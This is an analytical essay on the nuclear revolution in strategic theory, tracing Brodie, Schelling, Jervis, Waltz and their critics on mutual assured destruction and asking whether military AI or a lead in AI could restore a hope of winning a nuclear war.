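# Artificial intelligence and the nuclear revolution in strategic theory

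## What the nuclear revolution means

In strategic theory, the nuclear revolution is the thesis that all-out war is unwinnable between two states that can each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Its proponents hold that neither state can protect its people by military means, and that both therefore have reason to behave more cautiously than the great powers of earlier centuries did. The American strategist Bernard Brodie sketched the idea within months of Hiroshima, and the political scientist Robert Jervis stated it most fully in 1989.

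The thesis also offers a demanding standard for judging artificial intelligence (AI). Many inventions, such as the machine gun and radar, have changed how armies fight, but if Brodie and Jervis were right, nuclear weapons changed what fighting can achieve. To be revolutionary in that sense, AI would have to do the same, and not only make weapons better.

### From winning wars to averting them

In 1945 many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb thought it favoured the attacker. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led their laboratory, described it as a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. Otherwise, he argued, surprise would gain the attacker little, because it would destroy the enemy's cities only hours or days before losing its own. Even the victor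 would suffer far worse physical destruction than Germany had just suffered, and no victory would be worth that. He concluded, in the line that later writers quote most, that the chief purpose of the American military had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

Brodie's argument depends on the threat of retaliation, a condition often overlooked because the argument is so famous. He did not believe that the bomb made war impossible, and he thought that a state able to use it without substantial retaliation would be more tempted to attack. He therefore held that the first task of American security policy was to guarantee the ability to retaliate. The guarantee did not have to be perfect, since a good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough.

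*Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (Zellen, 2015) recounts that advocates of world government reacted bitterly to Brodie's essay and opposed its publication. Brodie had suggested that fear of retaliation might control the bomb, whereas they wanted a world government to control it.

### The power to hurt

Twenty years later, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling, gave a more general account of what had changed. Schelling distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants. The power to hurt influences the opponent's choices through fear of future pain, so it is most effective when its owner holds it in reserve.

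Military strength and the power to hurt also combine differently. Opposing strengths can cancel each other, so what matters is which state has more. The power to hurt does not cancel in this way, because a state's ability to burn its rival's cities does not protect its own. Two states can therefore devastate each other, even though they cannot both overpower each other.

Schelling argued that nuclear weapons changed the order and speed of events in war more than the capacity to kill. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could have exterminated its population without nuclear weapons, given enough time. In both world wars an army stood between the attacker and the enemy's civilians. The Germans of 1914–18 could not reach the French population until they had broken the Allied lines. Hitler's V-2 rocket could fly over the lines, but its payload was too small to matter.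 A nuclear-armed bomber or missile can pass over the army and ruin the country behind it. A state can therefore hurt its enemy without first winning, and winning does not protect it from being hurt. Because a nuclear war might take only hours, the belligerents may have no time to reconsider, whereas the governments of the First World War had four years in which they could have stopped.

Schelling, much like Brodie, argued that nuclear weapons deter war only if they can survive a surprise attack. If they are easy to destroy, the victim of a successful surprise attack cannot retaliate, and the weapons' efficiency makes them ideal for starting a war. He compared this to a gunfight in a Western town, where either man can kill the other but only the slower one dies. Less deadly guns might keep the peace better, because a wounded man could shoot back.

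### The vocabulary of deterrence

Strategists use *deterrence by denial* to mean discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, as a fortified border does. *Deterrence by punishment* means discouraging an attack by threatening unacceptable damage in return, as a missile submarine hidden in the ocean does. If that threat fails, a hundred million deaths in retaliation are, as Schelling put it, useless for halting the attack that provoked them.

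A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. A *secure second strike* is the ability to retaliate with devastating effect after absorbing such an attack. A large arsenal does not by itself provide this ability. Albert Wohlstetter made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959), where he criticized American planners for equating deterrence with matching or exceeding the enemy's ability to strike first. One outdated bomb from an obsolete aircraft might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so deterrence depends on the forces that would survive an attack.

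Attackers can also choose their targets. *Counterforce* targeting aims at the enemy's military forces, especially nuclear ones, and *countervalue* targeting aims at cities and the economy. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, proposed that even a major nuclear war should concentrate on military forces, and presented this as close to the traditional way of fighting. Schelling thought it was utterly different. Earlier armies attacked each other because they had no other way to achieve a decisive result, whereas McNamara wanted to spare the enemy's cities on purpose so that the United States could still threaten them.

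*Mutual assured destruction*, or MAD, is the condition in which two states each have a secure second strike against the other. McNamara had spoken of "Assured Destruction". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) credits Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, with adding "Mutual" in a newspaper article around 1970 to mock the arrangement as crazy. Brennan wanted missile defences instead. The acronym stuck, and people who thought the condition was inescapable used it too.

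### Jervis's argument

Jervis's 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* combined the ideas of Brodie, Schelling and others into a single theory of how states should be expected to behave under mutual assured destruction (MAD). Three decades later, Gavin introduced four scholars' reassessments of the book, along with a reply from Jervis, in *Book Review Roundtable*.

1. Nuclear weapons can destroy a whole society.
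2. Each of two rivals has a secure second strike, so neither can escape retaliation by attacking first.
3. The side that is losing, in any military sense, can therefore still destroy the side that is winning.
4. Neither side can defend its population. All it can do is make the other afraid to attack, and so deterrence by punishment takes the place of defence.
5. Military superiority no longer buys safety, and victory in an all-out war loses its meaning.

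The argument depends almost entirely on step 2, since the existence of nuclear weapons does not establish the conclusion by itself. Charles Glaser, a contributor to Gavin's roundtable, stresses that the theory covers only pairs of states that are actually in MAD. It gives no direct guidance on how the United States should treat a small nuclear power such as North Korea.

Step 5 depends on what "winning" means, which Jervis's earlier article, *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), explains more explicitly than the summaries of the book do. A country can win in the sense of ending up better off than it was before the war, or better off than if it had made the concessions needed to avoid the war. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but it made sense for them to fight because they did far better than they would have done under a Nazi victory. An all-out nuclear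 war would be a defeat in both senses.

American officials often preferred to judge a nuclear war by which side would be in better shape afterwards. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 defined sufficient forces as those that would leave the United States discernibly better off than the Soviet Union. Jervis called this way of thinking apolitical because it never relates the losses in a war to what the war was about, and so ignores whether the "winner" would regret having fought.

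The same article, a reply to a sceptic who thought nuclear weapons essentially irrelevant to the postwar peace, names three properties that conventional weapons lack: destructiveness, evenhandedness and speed. Destructiveness is the obvious one, but evenhandedness, the devastation of both sides, matters as much. At least one side in a conventional war can always hope to come through as the Allies did in the Second World War, which destroyed the regimes that began it. A conventional war also takes a long time to do enormous damage, so either government can seek terms before the damage becomes unbearable.

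Nuclear weapons can restrain leaders in a crisis even when neither side believes that the other would choose suicide. Jervis, following Schelling, argued that nobody has to choose it, because a limited clash might get out of hand and both governments know it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy learned that an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft had strayed over Russia through a navigational error, and remarked that there is always somebody "who doesn't get the word". The fear of losing control restrains the stronger side as well as the weaker. Krepon's *Robert Jervis* (2012) reproduces a passage from the 1989 book in which Jervis attributes restraint to the prospect of fighting the war rather than the possibility of losing it.

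From this Jervis derived five predictions:

- The superpowers will not go to war with each other.
- They will seldom find themselves in a crisis.
- A government with the upper hand in a negotiation will stop short of extracting all it could.
- States that want to keep things as they are will manage it without great difficulty.
- Who prevails in a dispute will depend only loosely on who has the stronger forces, nuclear or conventional.

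The last prediction is the boldest, since an older view of power politics holds that the better-armed state should usually get its way. If Jervis is right, a state with a secure second strike is safe even from a rival with a much larger arsenal, and it can stop treating each of its rival's new weapons as a threat to its existence. Historians and political scientists dispute how far the Cold War record fits these predictions.

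Jervis's remark that MAD is a fact, not a policy, has outlived most of the debates of the 1980s. Critics had attacked MAD as though it were a plan to destroy the enemy's cities in one massive strike. In Gavin's roundtable, Glaser explains that both superpowers were open to society-ending retaliation, and that either could do essentially as much damage in a second strike as in a first. A government in that position may plan for limited strikes, strikes only on missile silos, or a single all-out attack, but its own cities remain just as exposed whichever it picks. No new doctrine can therefore end the nuclear revolution, but a new technology might if it could reliably take away the other side's ability to retaliate.

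### Four tests for a rival revolution

To be revolutionary in the same sense, another technology would have to reproduce the four conditions on which this argument depends.

The technology must make *unavoidable punishment* possible. A state must be able to do ruinous harm to a rival without first defeating its armed forces, and the rival must have no way to prevent it. A weapon that only wins battles faster fails this test because the state must still defeat the rival's army first.

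*Mutuality* means that both sides must hold the power at once. When only one does, it dominates the other or is at least tempted to try. Brodie saw such a monopoly first-hand, since only the United States then had atomic bombs. He expected it to be short-lived, and thought that a concealed monopoly in the future would be among the most disastrous situations imaginable.

Mutual vulnerability can change how states behave in a lasting way only if it survives the efforts of a rich and capable rival to escape it. Glaser argues that nuclear retaliation has been so hard to defeat because warheads are immensely destructive, cheap for a superpower, and easy to hide or move, and because destroying somewhere between tens and a few hundred targets would bring down a society. Each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads in the Cold War, so an attacker who destroyed 97 per cent of them would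 still leave about 300. Jervis assumed that neither superpower would ever let the other gain a decisive lead. Austin Long objects, in the same Gavin roundtable, that MAD is a variable and can fade after it has appeared.

Deterrence depends on what the leaders being deterred believe, so a capability that is secret, or that rivals do not believe in, does not deter them. In the 2020 reply, Jervis accepted that if the nuclear revolution exists, it must show in the way leaders act, and pointed to the 1985 joint statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Jervis observed that no leaders before 1945 could have said such a thing. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote that leaders would recognise in advance that a decision bringing even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities was a catastrophic blunder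 (quoted in Forsyth 2012, *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*).

### Three things called AI

Early in this discussion, Schelling listed "computerized programs that threaten to take the war out of human hands" among the differences between nuclear weapons and bayonets. The term AI now covers at least three things that bear on strategy, and they relate to different parts of the four tests.

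The most familiar military use of AI is software in weapons, sensors and planning, such as programs that pick out a missile launcher in a satellite image, steer a drone or draw up a list of targets. Such software has no destructive power of its own. It matters to the nuclear revolution if it makes other equipment good enough at finding hidden forces or intercepting warheads that a state could attack and escape nuclear retaliation. It also matters if it helps the other side keep its forces hidden.

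Machines that advise on or make strategic decisions can change who, or what, recognises the danger, even if the weapons stay the same. They might judge whether a warning of attack is genuine, or recommend a reply to it. In Jervis's account, caution comes from frightened human beings such as Kennedy. Schelling, writing about drivers who bluff each other at a crossroads, noted in passing that the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle.

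No one has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Claims about it are much larger than claims about existing AI, because it might invent weapons, defences and strategies together. If one state got it first and could keep it from others, the nearest precedent in nuclear history would be the American monopoly of 1945 rather than the mutual vulnerability that Jervis had in mind.

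## Whether nuclear weapons had the effects the theory predicts

Scholars have had more than three decades to check Jervis's predictions against the archives, and they still disagree about the result. How much AI would have to do to upset nuclear deterrence depends on who is right. If mutual vulnerability is close to permanent, a new technology must do something extraordinary to disturb it. But if the Soviet Union nearly lost its second-strike capability in the 1980s because its technology was backward, a large enough lead in AI might threaten another state's deterrent in the same way.

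### States went on competing

Nuclear-armed governments bought many weapons that they would have had little reason to buy if they had believed the theory. Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist writing in Gavin's roundtable, says the theory should have produced small arsenals designed only to retaliate, modest conventional forces, few great-power crises and no pursuit of missile defence. Instead, Richard Nixon believed in the advantages of nuclear superiority, and Ronald Reagan hoped to escape vulnerability through the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence programme. In 2002 George W. Bush abandoned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the agreement that came closest to writing mutual vulnerability into law. Tannenwald also points to India and Pakistan, whose 2019 crisis suggested that both now escalate on purpose.

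In *The Revolution that Failed*, Brendan Rittenhouse Green uses the history of the late Cold War to dispute the theory. According to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, a set of reviews of the book, Green's central puzzle is why the superpowers, especially the United States, kept up the arms race between 1969 and 1979, when both already had large nuclear forces.

Jervis's explanation was "conventionalization", meaning that officials were still trying to understand nuclear weapons with pre-nuclear ideas. Destroying as much of the enemy's striking force as possible makes sense when it protects one's own country. American planners kept this as their basic approach to general war even though it could not have protected American society. Some may have doubted that superiority had any military use, yet wanted it because they thought it impressed the Soviets. Jervis observed that such arguments are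 self-perpetuating.

A theory that predicts restraint and blames every lapse on muddled thinking is hard to refute. Jervis acknowledged this problem in 2020. He had described how states behave under MAD while also urging them to behave that way, which was necessary only because they did not. He admitted that he had played down this discrepancy because dwelling on how firmly officials rejected the theory would have weakened his case against their policies. He also accepted that their hope of escaping MAD had been stronger than he had realised. Henry Kissinger, for instance, told colleagues in 1969 that the scale of possible Soviet retaliation would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis.

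Jervis still argued that, whatever weapons they bought, American and Soviet leaders acted in bargaining and in crises as though all-out war would be an unimaginable disaster. Some Soviet evidence supports him. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes a 1968 Defence Ministry study showing that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

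Tannenwald agrees that the theory holds in one important respect, since the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Long (2026), in *History, Strategy, and Technology*, describes the whole period as an era of nuclear peace, despite its close calls. This record is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks, because by Jervis's own dating, as Long reads it, the Soviet Union had no truly survivable second strike until some point between 1962 and 1972. Mutual assured destruction therefore cannot explain the first two decades of non-use. Tannenwald attributes non-use partly to a norm, or even a taboo, against using the weapons.

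Scholars also disagree about whether nuclear superiority wins disputes. Those who think it does cite the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines all four cases and argues that they have neglected the primary sources or read them selectively. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reads the record differently, but Jervis thought Kroenig's measures of the nuclear balance too crude to be useful. Jervis allowed, however, that the Reagan administration may have been readier to provoke the Soviet military because it believed that American superiority would inhibit a dangerous response.

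### Mutual vulnerability as a variable

Austin Long, Green, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press question a more basic assumption, that mutual vulnerability was as secure as Jervis supposed. If MAD is a variable, as Long holds, the officials who sought an advantage were not simply confused, because an advantage was at least partly attainable.

Their evidence comes largely from the history of intelligence. Analysts had long assumed that an attacker had little chance of finding missile submarines and mobile launchers. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) argues that the United States built substantial capabilities for tracking both, with important successes. Lieber and Press add, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), that during some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine. Jervis had thought the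 Soviet submarine force clearly invulnerable, but he accepted that it was not. Its submarines had to pass through choke points to reach the open ocean.

Long traces the mistake to an assumption that Jervis shared with Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power: each superpower could match the other from its own resources. In *Variable MADness*, a later summary of the argument, Long writes that this stopped being true in the late Cold War. He uses the term "constitutional fitness" for how well a state's political and economic arrangements suit it to a particular military contest. The Soviet system suited the early contest, which rewarded mass production. The Soviet strategic force was small and easy to destroy in 1962, but by the end of the decade it had roughly as many weapons as the American force and was much harder to destroy.

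From the 1970s, the nuclear contest depended on accuracy, quiet submarines and satellites, and the Soviet Union fell behind. Arms control worsened the Soviet position by limiting the number of weapons far more than their quality. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) extends this history to the 1991 START I treaty, which limited the two sides' strategic weapons. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, but the treaty followed the American idea of it, and the United States used the concept to shift the nuclear balance in its favor.

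### What Soviet officials feared

In Gavin's roundtable, Long cites a 1980s memorandum by a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry. The adviser estimated how many enemy targets the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles, could hit after absorbing an attack.

| Date | Targets hit in retaliation | Share of the 200 required |
|---|---|---|
| When written (1980s) | 80 | 40% |
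| 1995 (projected) | 100 | 50% |
| 2000 (projected) | 150 | 75% |

The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, but a secret American review, declassified in 2015, judged that force "highly vulnerable" to a surprise attack.

The memorandum is good evidence of anxiety but weaker evidence that MAD had ended. The projected force improves over time, although it never reaches the required level. 80 nuclear strikes on the United States would have been an unprecedented catastrophe. Glaser estimates that bringing down a society would take strikes on anywhere from tens of targets to a few hundred, so even the lowest Soviet figure falls within his range. Long rightly concludes only that mutual second strike could recede at least in the minds of some Soviet leaders.

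*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), which draws on Soviet archives, reports that the Soviet leadership debated in the late 1960s and early 1970s whether to keep vulnerable missiles, useful mainly for striking first, or to build forces that could retaliate. The leadership chose to put multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, much as Jervis's theory would recommend. American intelligence estimated in 1978 that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet silo-based missiles could survive an American first strike, nominally enough to hit far more than 80 targets. However, about 40 per cent of the silos were still "soft" in 1979.

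A surviving missile is also useless if nobody can order its launch. The Communist Party would not delegate that authority to the military, and it had no settled order of succession for its own leadership. When Leonid Brezhnev died in November 1982, Soviet officers worried about who could authorise retaliation if the Americans attacked. Poor early-warning systems made it difficult, perhaps impossible, for the Soviets to fire before an attack landed. The Soviet response included Perimetr, a semi-automatic launch system.

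Keeping up was also expensive. Long puts Soviet spending on the military competition in the early 1980s at 16 to 25 per cent of gross domestic product, against at most 7 or 8 per cent for the United States. The lower Soviet figure comes from the CIA and the higher one from the Russian historian Irina Bystrova, who also estimates that the defence sector absorbed three-quarters of Soviet investment in research and development.

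In 1983 these worries contributed to what historians call the war scare. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader and a former head of the KGB, feared that the Americans might soon be ready "to take the fatal step". He ordered a major intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack. That November, NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. An American general reported that a Soviet air army responded with an alert that included preparations for immediate nuclear use (National Security Archive 2025). In the secret review it completed in 1990, an American presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger".

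It is uncertain how frightened the Soviets were. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, found that the intelligence programme, Project RYaN, was nowhere near operational at the time and that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly. A CIA report in the National Security Archive collection leaves open how far parts of the Soviet security apparatus created or used the scare for their own ends. Long distinguishes the broader fear of 1983 from Able Archer and thinks accounts of the exercise have probably exaggerated its danger. His argument can still hold if Miles is right, because it requires only that Soviet leaders doubted their second-strike capability, not that they came close to launching a strike.

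American officials had a similar fear, but theirs was mistaken. In the late 1970s many of them warned of a "window of vulnerability" in which Soviet missiles could destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles. Podvig shows that US intelligence expected half the warheads on a new generation of Soviet missiles to land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets, whereas Soviet planners, working from flight tests, put the figure at 350 to 400 metres. By 1991 the Soviet force had only just gained the ability to destroy silos that American analysts had attributed to it a decade earlier. Each superpower had thus feared that the other was escaping mutual vulnerability, though Jervis came to think that the Soviets had the better reason to worry.

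### Marshal Ogarkov and the computer gap

In March 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb that the Soviet Union could not equal the quality of American arms "for a generation or two", because modern military power depended on technology and technology depended on computers. Small children in the United States played with computers, he said, while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. The Soviet state also could not let computers spread freely through society. Catching up would take an economic revolution, and Ogarkov wondered whether that was possible without a political one.

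The evidence for this conversation is Gelb's recollection. He recounted it in 1992, after the Soviet collapse had made Ogarkov look prophetic, and described it in RealClearWorld's *Reagan's Cold War Victory a Myth* (2011) as mostly off the record. In the later account, Ogarkov also says that the Cold War is over and the Americans have won. Long documents the technological lag in submarines, air defence, satellites and command systems, so the evidence for it does not depend on Gelb's memory.

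The Soviet lag in computing is the closest precedent for fears about a gap in AI. Computers mattered because they improved much of the equipment that can threaten or protect a second strike, from missile guidance to early warning. Counting warheads would not have revealed who was ahead. The lag was also rooted in the Soviet political system, so money and espionage could narrow it but not remove it. A government behind in AI today could likewise have plenty of warheads and still doubt that they will be usable in twenty years.

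Those doubts can be dangerous even if the leading state does not intend to attack. The 1990 review criticised American intelligence for assuming that Soviet leaders shared its certainty that the United States would not start a war. Mikhail Gorbachev responded to a competition the Soviet Union was losing with risky reforms at home, but Long concedes that a more hawkish leader might have chosen differently, perhaps with disastrous results.

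The Soviet economy was failing in many ways at once, so it is hard to say how much of the fear was due to computers. A reader who replied to *Variable MADness* argued that Moscow could easily have maintained MAD, but overstretched itself by seeking parity, a much harder goal. If that is right, a state that seeks only reliable retaliation could tolerate a much larger technological gap than one that insists on matching its rival.

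### Glaser's defence

Glaser accepts much of the new history but still expects capable superpowers to preserve MAD, because cheap and destructive warheads still favour the side that retaliates. That side can respond to a better attacker by building more warheads. Lieber and Press partly agree, as they think the most powerful countries should still be able to keep their forces safe, at greater cost, while weaker ones struggle.

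Glaser's most useful refinement is to distinguish permanent MAD from MAD that might end. Jervis wrote in 1989 that a shield over a whole society was impossible "in this century if not forever", and Glaser points out that "in this century" and "forever" have different consequences. If nobody can ever escape MAD, states have little to compete over. If defences will be ineffective for only a decade or two, both sides have reason to start work on them now. Even a small but realistic chance of escape should intensify the competition. On this reading, the arms race that troubled Tannenwald and Green does not show that MAD was absent, because governments may have been vulnerable throughout but doubted that they would remain so.

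Glaser expects most of Jervis's predictions to hold despite such doubts. As long as an all-out war would destroy both countries, they will probably avoid war and be careful in crises, even if they race to build weapons. He also rejects Lieber and Press's inference that states will try to break the nuclear stalemate whenever they can. A state can protect its own ability to retaliate without threatening its rival's. This makes sense when retaliation is at least as easy as damage limitation, and when a state that remains highly vulnerable would gain little from being somewhat less vulnerable than its rival.

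### What each version implies for a new technology

If Jervis's original account is right, even a very large lead in AI would not change the basic situation unless it allowed a state to prevent nearly all retaliation. Even a state whose software could find half of a rival's large arsenal would still lose its cities in a war.

Tannenwald's evidence suggests that governments would pursue such software anyway. An international race for military AI would therefore be weak evidence that AI can end mutual vulnerability, because governments spent heavily on nuclear superiority even when some of their own planners doubted that it was useful.

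In Long's version, no single breakthrough is necessary if one state has a broad lead for long enough and its rival's economy or political system cannot respond. AI would then undo the nuclear revolution between those two states by restoring some hope of winning to one of them. Long also does not assume that the United States will be as fit for the next competition as it was for the last.

For Glaser, the answer depends on how much AI helps the attacker compared with the defender. A 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society criticised Lieber and Press for not making this comparison in their work on modern sensors and accurate weapons. AI for finding launchers threatens the defender's second-strike capability only if it improves faster than the means of hiding them, which AI may also improve.

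## Absolute weapons, relative advantage and how much is enough

Glaser's test compares the attacker's progress with the defender's, which is how strategists judge most military technology. Nuclear deterrence is unusual because the comparison largely stops mattering once a state has a secure second strike. If AI has no comparable threshold and even a small lead remains useful, competition in AI will look more like the naval and air races of the early twentieth century than like nuclear deterrence.

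### Weapons that do not fight their like

The value of most weapons depends on what the enemy has. Command of the air changed hands several times in the First World War. Time magazine, writing in about 1939, attributed this partly to numbers and partly to one side introducing a new aircraft that could outfight the other's. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought*, with its longer-ranged and more powerful guns, made older battleships obsolete.

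Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, pointed out that a missile aimed at a city stays just as dangerous after the enemy builds a better one, because it never has to defeat the enemy's missiles. He took the point from Brodie, who had written that weapons that do not have to fight others of the same kind do not become useless when superior types appear. Waltz added that they do have to survive attack by weapons of the same kind, but he thought that a much simpler problem.

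An *absolute weapon* is one whose value depends on reaching a fixed level of destruction, and hardly at all on having more of them than a rival. The phrase comes from the title of the 1946 book that Brodie edited. William Fox, a contributor, wrote that arguments about relative advantage lose their point when the weapon is absolute.

Waltz turned this into a rule for sizing a nuclear force. He argued that a force meant to fight other forces has to match them, since the stronger side may win, but one meant only to punish has no use for more weapons once it can do unacceptable damage. "More is not better if less is enough," he wrote. He found the same reasoning in Donald Quarles, President Eisenhower's air force secretary, who measured the "sufficiency" of air power by the mission rather than the relative strength of the two sides. *Sufficiency* is the level of force beyond which more weapons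 add little to deterrence.

Waltz held that comparing arsenals is irrelevant as long as no state can launch a disarming attack with high confidence, and he made an exception for a breakthrough in missile defence. In *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, Waltz (1990) again contrasted conventional with nuclear logic and concluded that nuclear weapons offer security at reasonable cost.

Waltz later went further and claimed that nuclear weapons also cancel an opponent's conventional superiority, because anyone who escalates a conventional war risks a nuclear strike. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* criticises this claim. If Waltz were right, an AI-equipped army would gain its owner little against any nuclear-armed state. But his own 1981 work limits the claim by accepting that nuclear threats are believable only in defence of vital interests and do not cover disputed territory,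 which leaves many conflicts in which conventional superiority could still matter.

### How the Pentagon calculated enough

In the 1960s McNamara's officials tried to quantify how much nuclear force was enough. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who both worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, later described the standard in a book summarised in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. After a Soviet attack, American forces should still be able to kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 50 per cent of Soviet industry. Enthoven and Smith wrote that McNamara had made this judgement and that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted it. In a 1962 memorandum to Kennedy, McNamara had set the figure for industry higher, at more than two-thirds, and conceded that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was necessary.

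McNamara also presented estimates of the damage that different numbers of warheads would do to Soviet cities. The figures below are for one-megaton warheads that reach their targets and a population with little protection from fallout.

| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
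| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

The returns diminish because a country has only so many large cities, and the first warheads fall on the biggest concentrations of people and factories. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads adds only three percentage points to the industrial damage. Beyond about 850 warheads, McNamara said, the United States would be attacking places with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants. Leitenberg (2026) notes in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that cities also do not move, so the list of targets stays roughly constant and the outcome depends on the attacker's arsenal.

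Analysts call the bend in this curve the "knee" and usually put it at 400 warheads. The bend is sharp for industry but gentle for population. Between 200 and 400 warheads, each additional hundred would kill another 4.5 per cent of the population, and between 400 and 800, another 2.75 per cent. The choice of 400 was therefore partly subjective. The Systems Analysis Office's own estimates were higher for small numbers of warheads. It estimated that 200 would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry, which would already have met the standard.

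Because arsenals contain warheads of many sizes, planners converted them to a common unit, *equivalent megatonnage* (EMT). For N warheads, each with a yield of Y megatons,

EMT = N × Y^(2/3)

The exponent is two-thirds because the radius within which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area grows with the square of the radius. A one-megaton warhead therefore devastates only about 4.6 times the area that a 100-kiloton warhead does, although it is ten times as powerful. Four hundred one-megaton warheads make 400 EMT. A 100-kiloton warhead counts as 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.215 EMT, so the same total takes about 1,860 of them. The formula works best for sprawling cities. One warhead of either size is enough to destroy a small town, so there the conversion exaggerates how many small warheads an attacker would need.

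All these figures refer to warheads that reach their targets. If half of a state's warheads survived a first strike and four-fifths of those worked, it would have to deploy 1,000 one-megaton warheads to deliver 400.

The damage estimates are also less exact than the percentages suggest. *The Physical Consequences of Nuclear Weapons Use*, by Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, finds very large uncertainties even in the physical effects, partly because nobody can predict well what would happen to the infrastructure that sustains a society. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) treats a 400-warhead exchange as a "moderate-scale" case and warns that even limited nuclear wars may have significant effects worldwide. McNamara's table covers only deaths and destroyed industry inside the Soviet Union. These omissions suggest that the real threshold for an intolerable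 war is below 400 warheads.

Waltz thought deterrence required much less. He argued that McNamara's question about fractions of population and industry was useful for drawing up a budget but wrong as strategy, because leaders are deterred by not knowing how much damage they will suffer. He used the example of China, which a 1979 study had doubted could deter the Soviet Union. China had at most 160 missiles of uncertain reliability and 80 obsolete bombers, and the Soviets had almost certainly located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that "virtually all" was not good enough. He thought no political aim was worth losing Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, when the Soviets could not be sure that Moscow would survive either.

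Forsyth (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons and Political Behavior*, makes a similar case for a modern American force. A state with several hundred weapons could lose half of them to a surprise attack and still strike back more than 100 times. A government that accepts Waltz's reasoning would stop at dozens of deliverable warheads, and one that accepts McNamara's at hundreds, but neither would have a reason to match its rival's arsenal.

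### Why the superpowers bought more than enough

Both superpowers built arsenals far beyond these levels. A critic of Waltz can fairly ask how useful the idea of sufficiency is if the two states with the most experience of nuclear weapons ignored it.

American governments did adopt the word "sufficiency". Soon after taking office in January 1969, Nixon told reporters that he preferred it to "superiority" as a description of what the United States needed. But the formal criteria his administration issued that June went beyond a reliable second strike. They also required that the Soviet Union be unable to inflict significantly more death and industrial damage than it would suffer itself. This requirement brought back the kind of comparison between the two sides that Quarles had used the word to avoid.

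In July 1974 Kissinger, exasperated after arms control talks in Moscow, asked at a press conference what in the name of God strategic superiority was, and what anyone could do with it when there were already so many nuclear weapons. He was defending his negotiations against critics at home and later said he regretted the remark, so it is weaker evidence than writers on deterrence often suggest when they quote it as an admission that the arms race had lost its purpose.

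His question had an answer, though perhaps not a good one. McNamara had written in his 1962 memorandum that once the United States could be sure of destroying Soviet society, any further offensive weapons had to be justified by how far they limited damage to the United States. In practice, limiting damage meant destroying Soviet weapons before they could be launched, so the list of targets grew whenever the Soviet Union built another missile silo.

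Whether a nuclear weapon is *absolute* therefore depends more on its mission than on the weapon itself. A warhead that is absolute when aimed at a city is relative when aimed at a silo. A Hoover Institution essay argues, against the 1946 book, that the difference between 2,000 bombs and 6,000 is meaningless only if neither side does anything to reduce the other's stock. A Cold War study, *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, argued that the United States could keep a significant measure of superiority in many likely futures. It warned that giving up that superiority would be an experiment, and that any bad results would be hard to reverse.

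This objection refutes the simple claim that numbers never matter, but not Waltz's conditional one, because he accepted that an arms race makes sense if a disarming first strike is within reach. The thousands of extra warheads are evidence that governments hoped to limit damage or wanted to reassure allies. Forsyth regards reassuring allies as the only reason besides limiting damage for a large American force. The size of the arsenals doesn't show that the 5,000th warhead frightened the other side more than the 500th.

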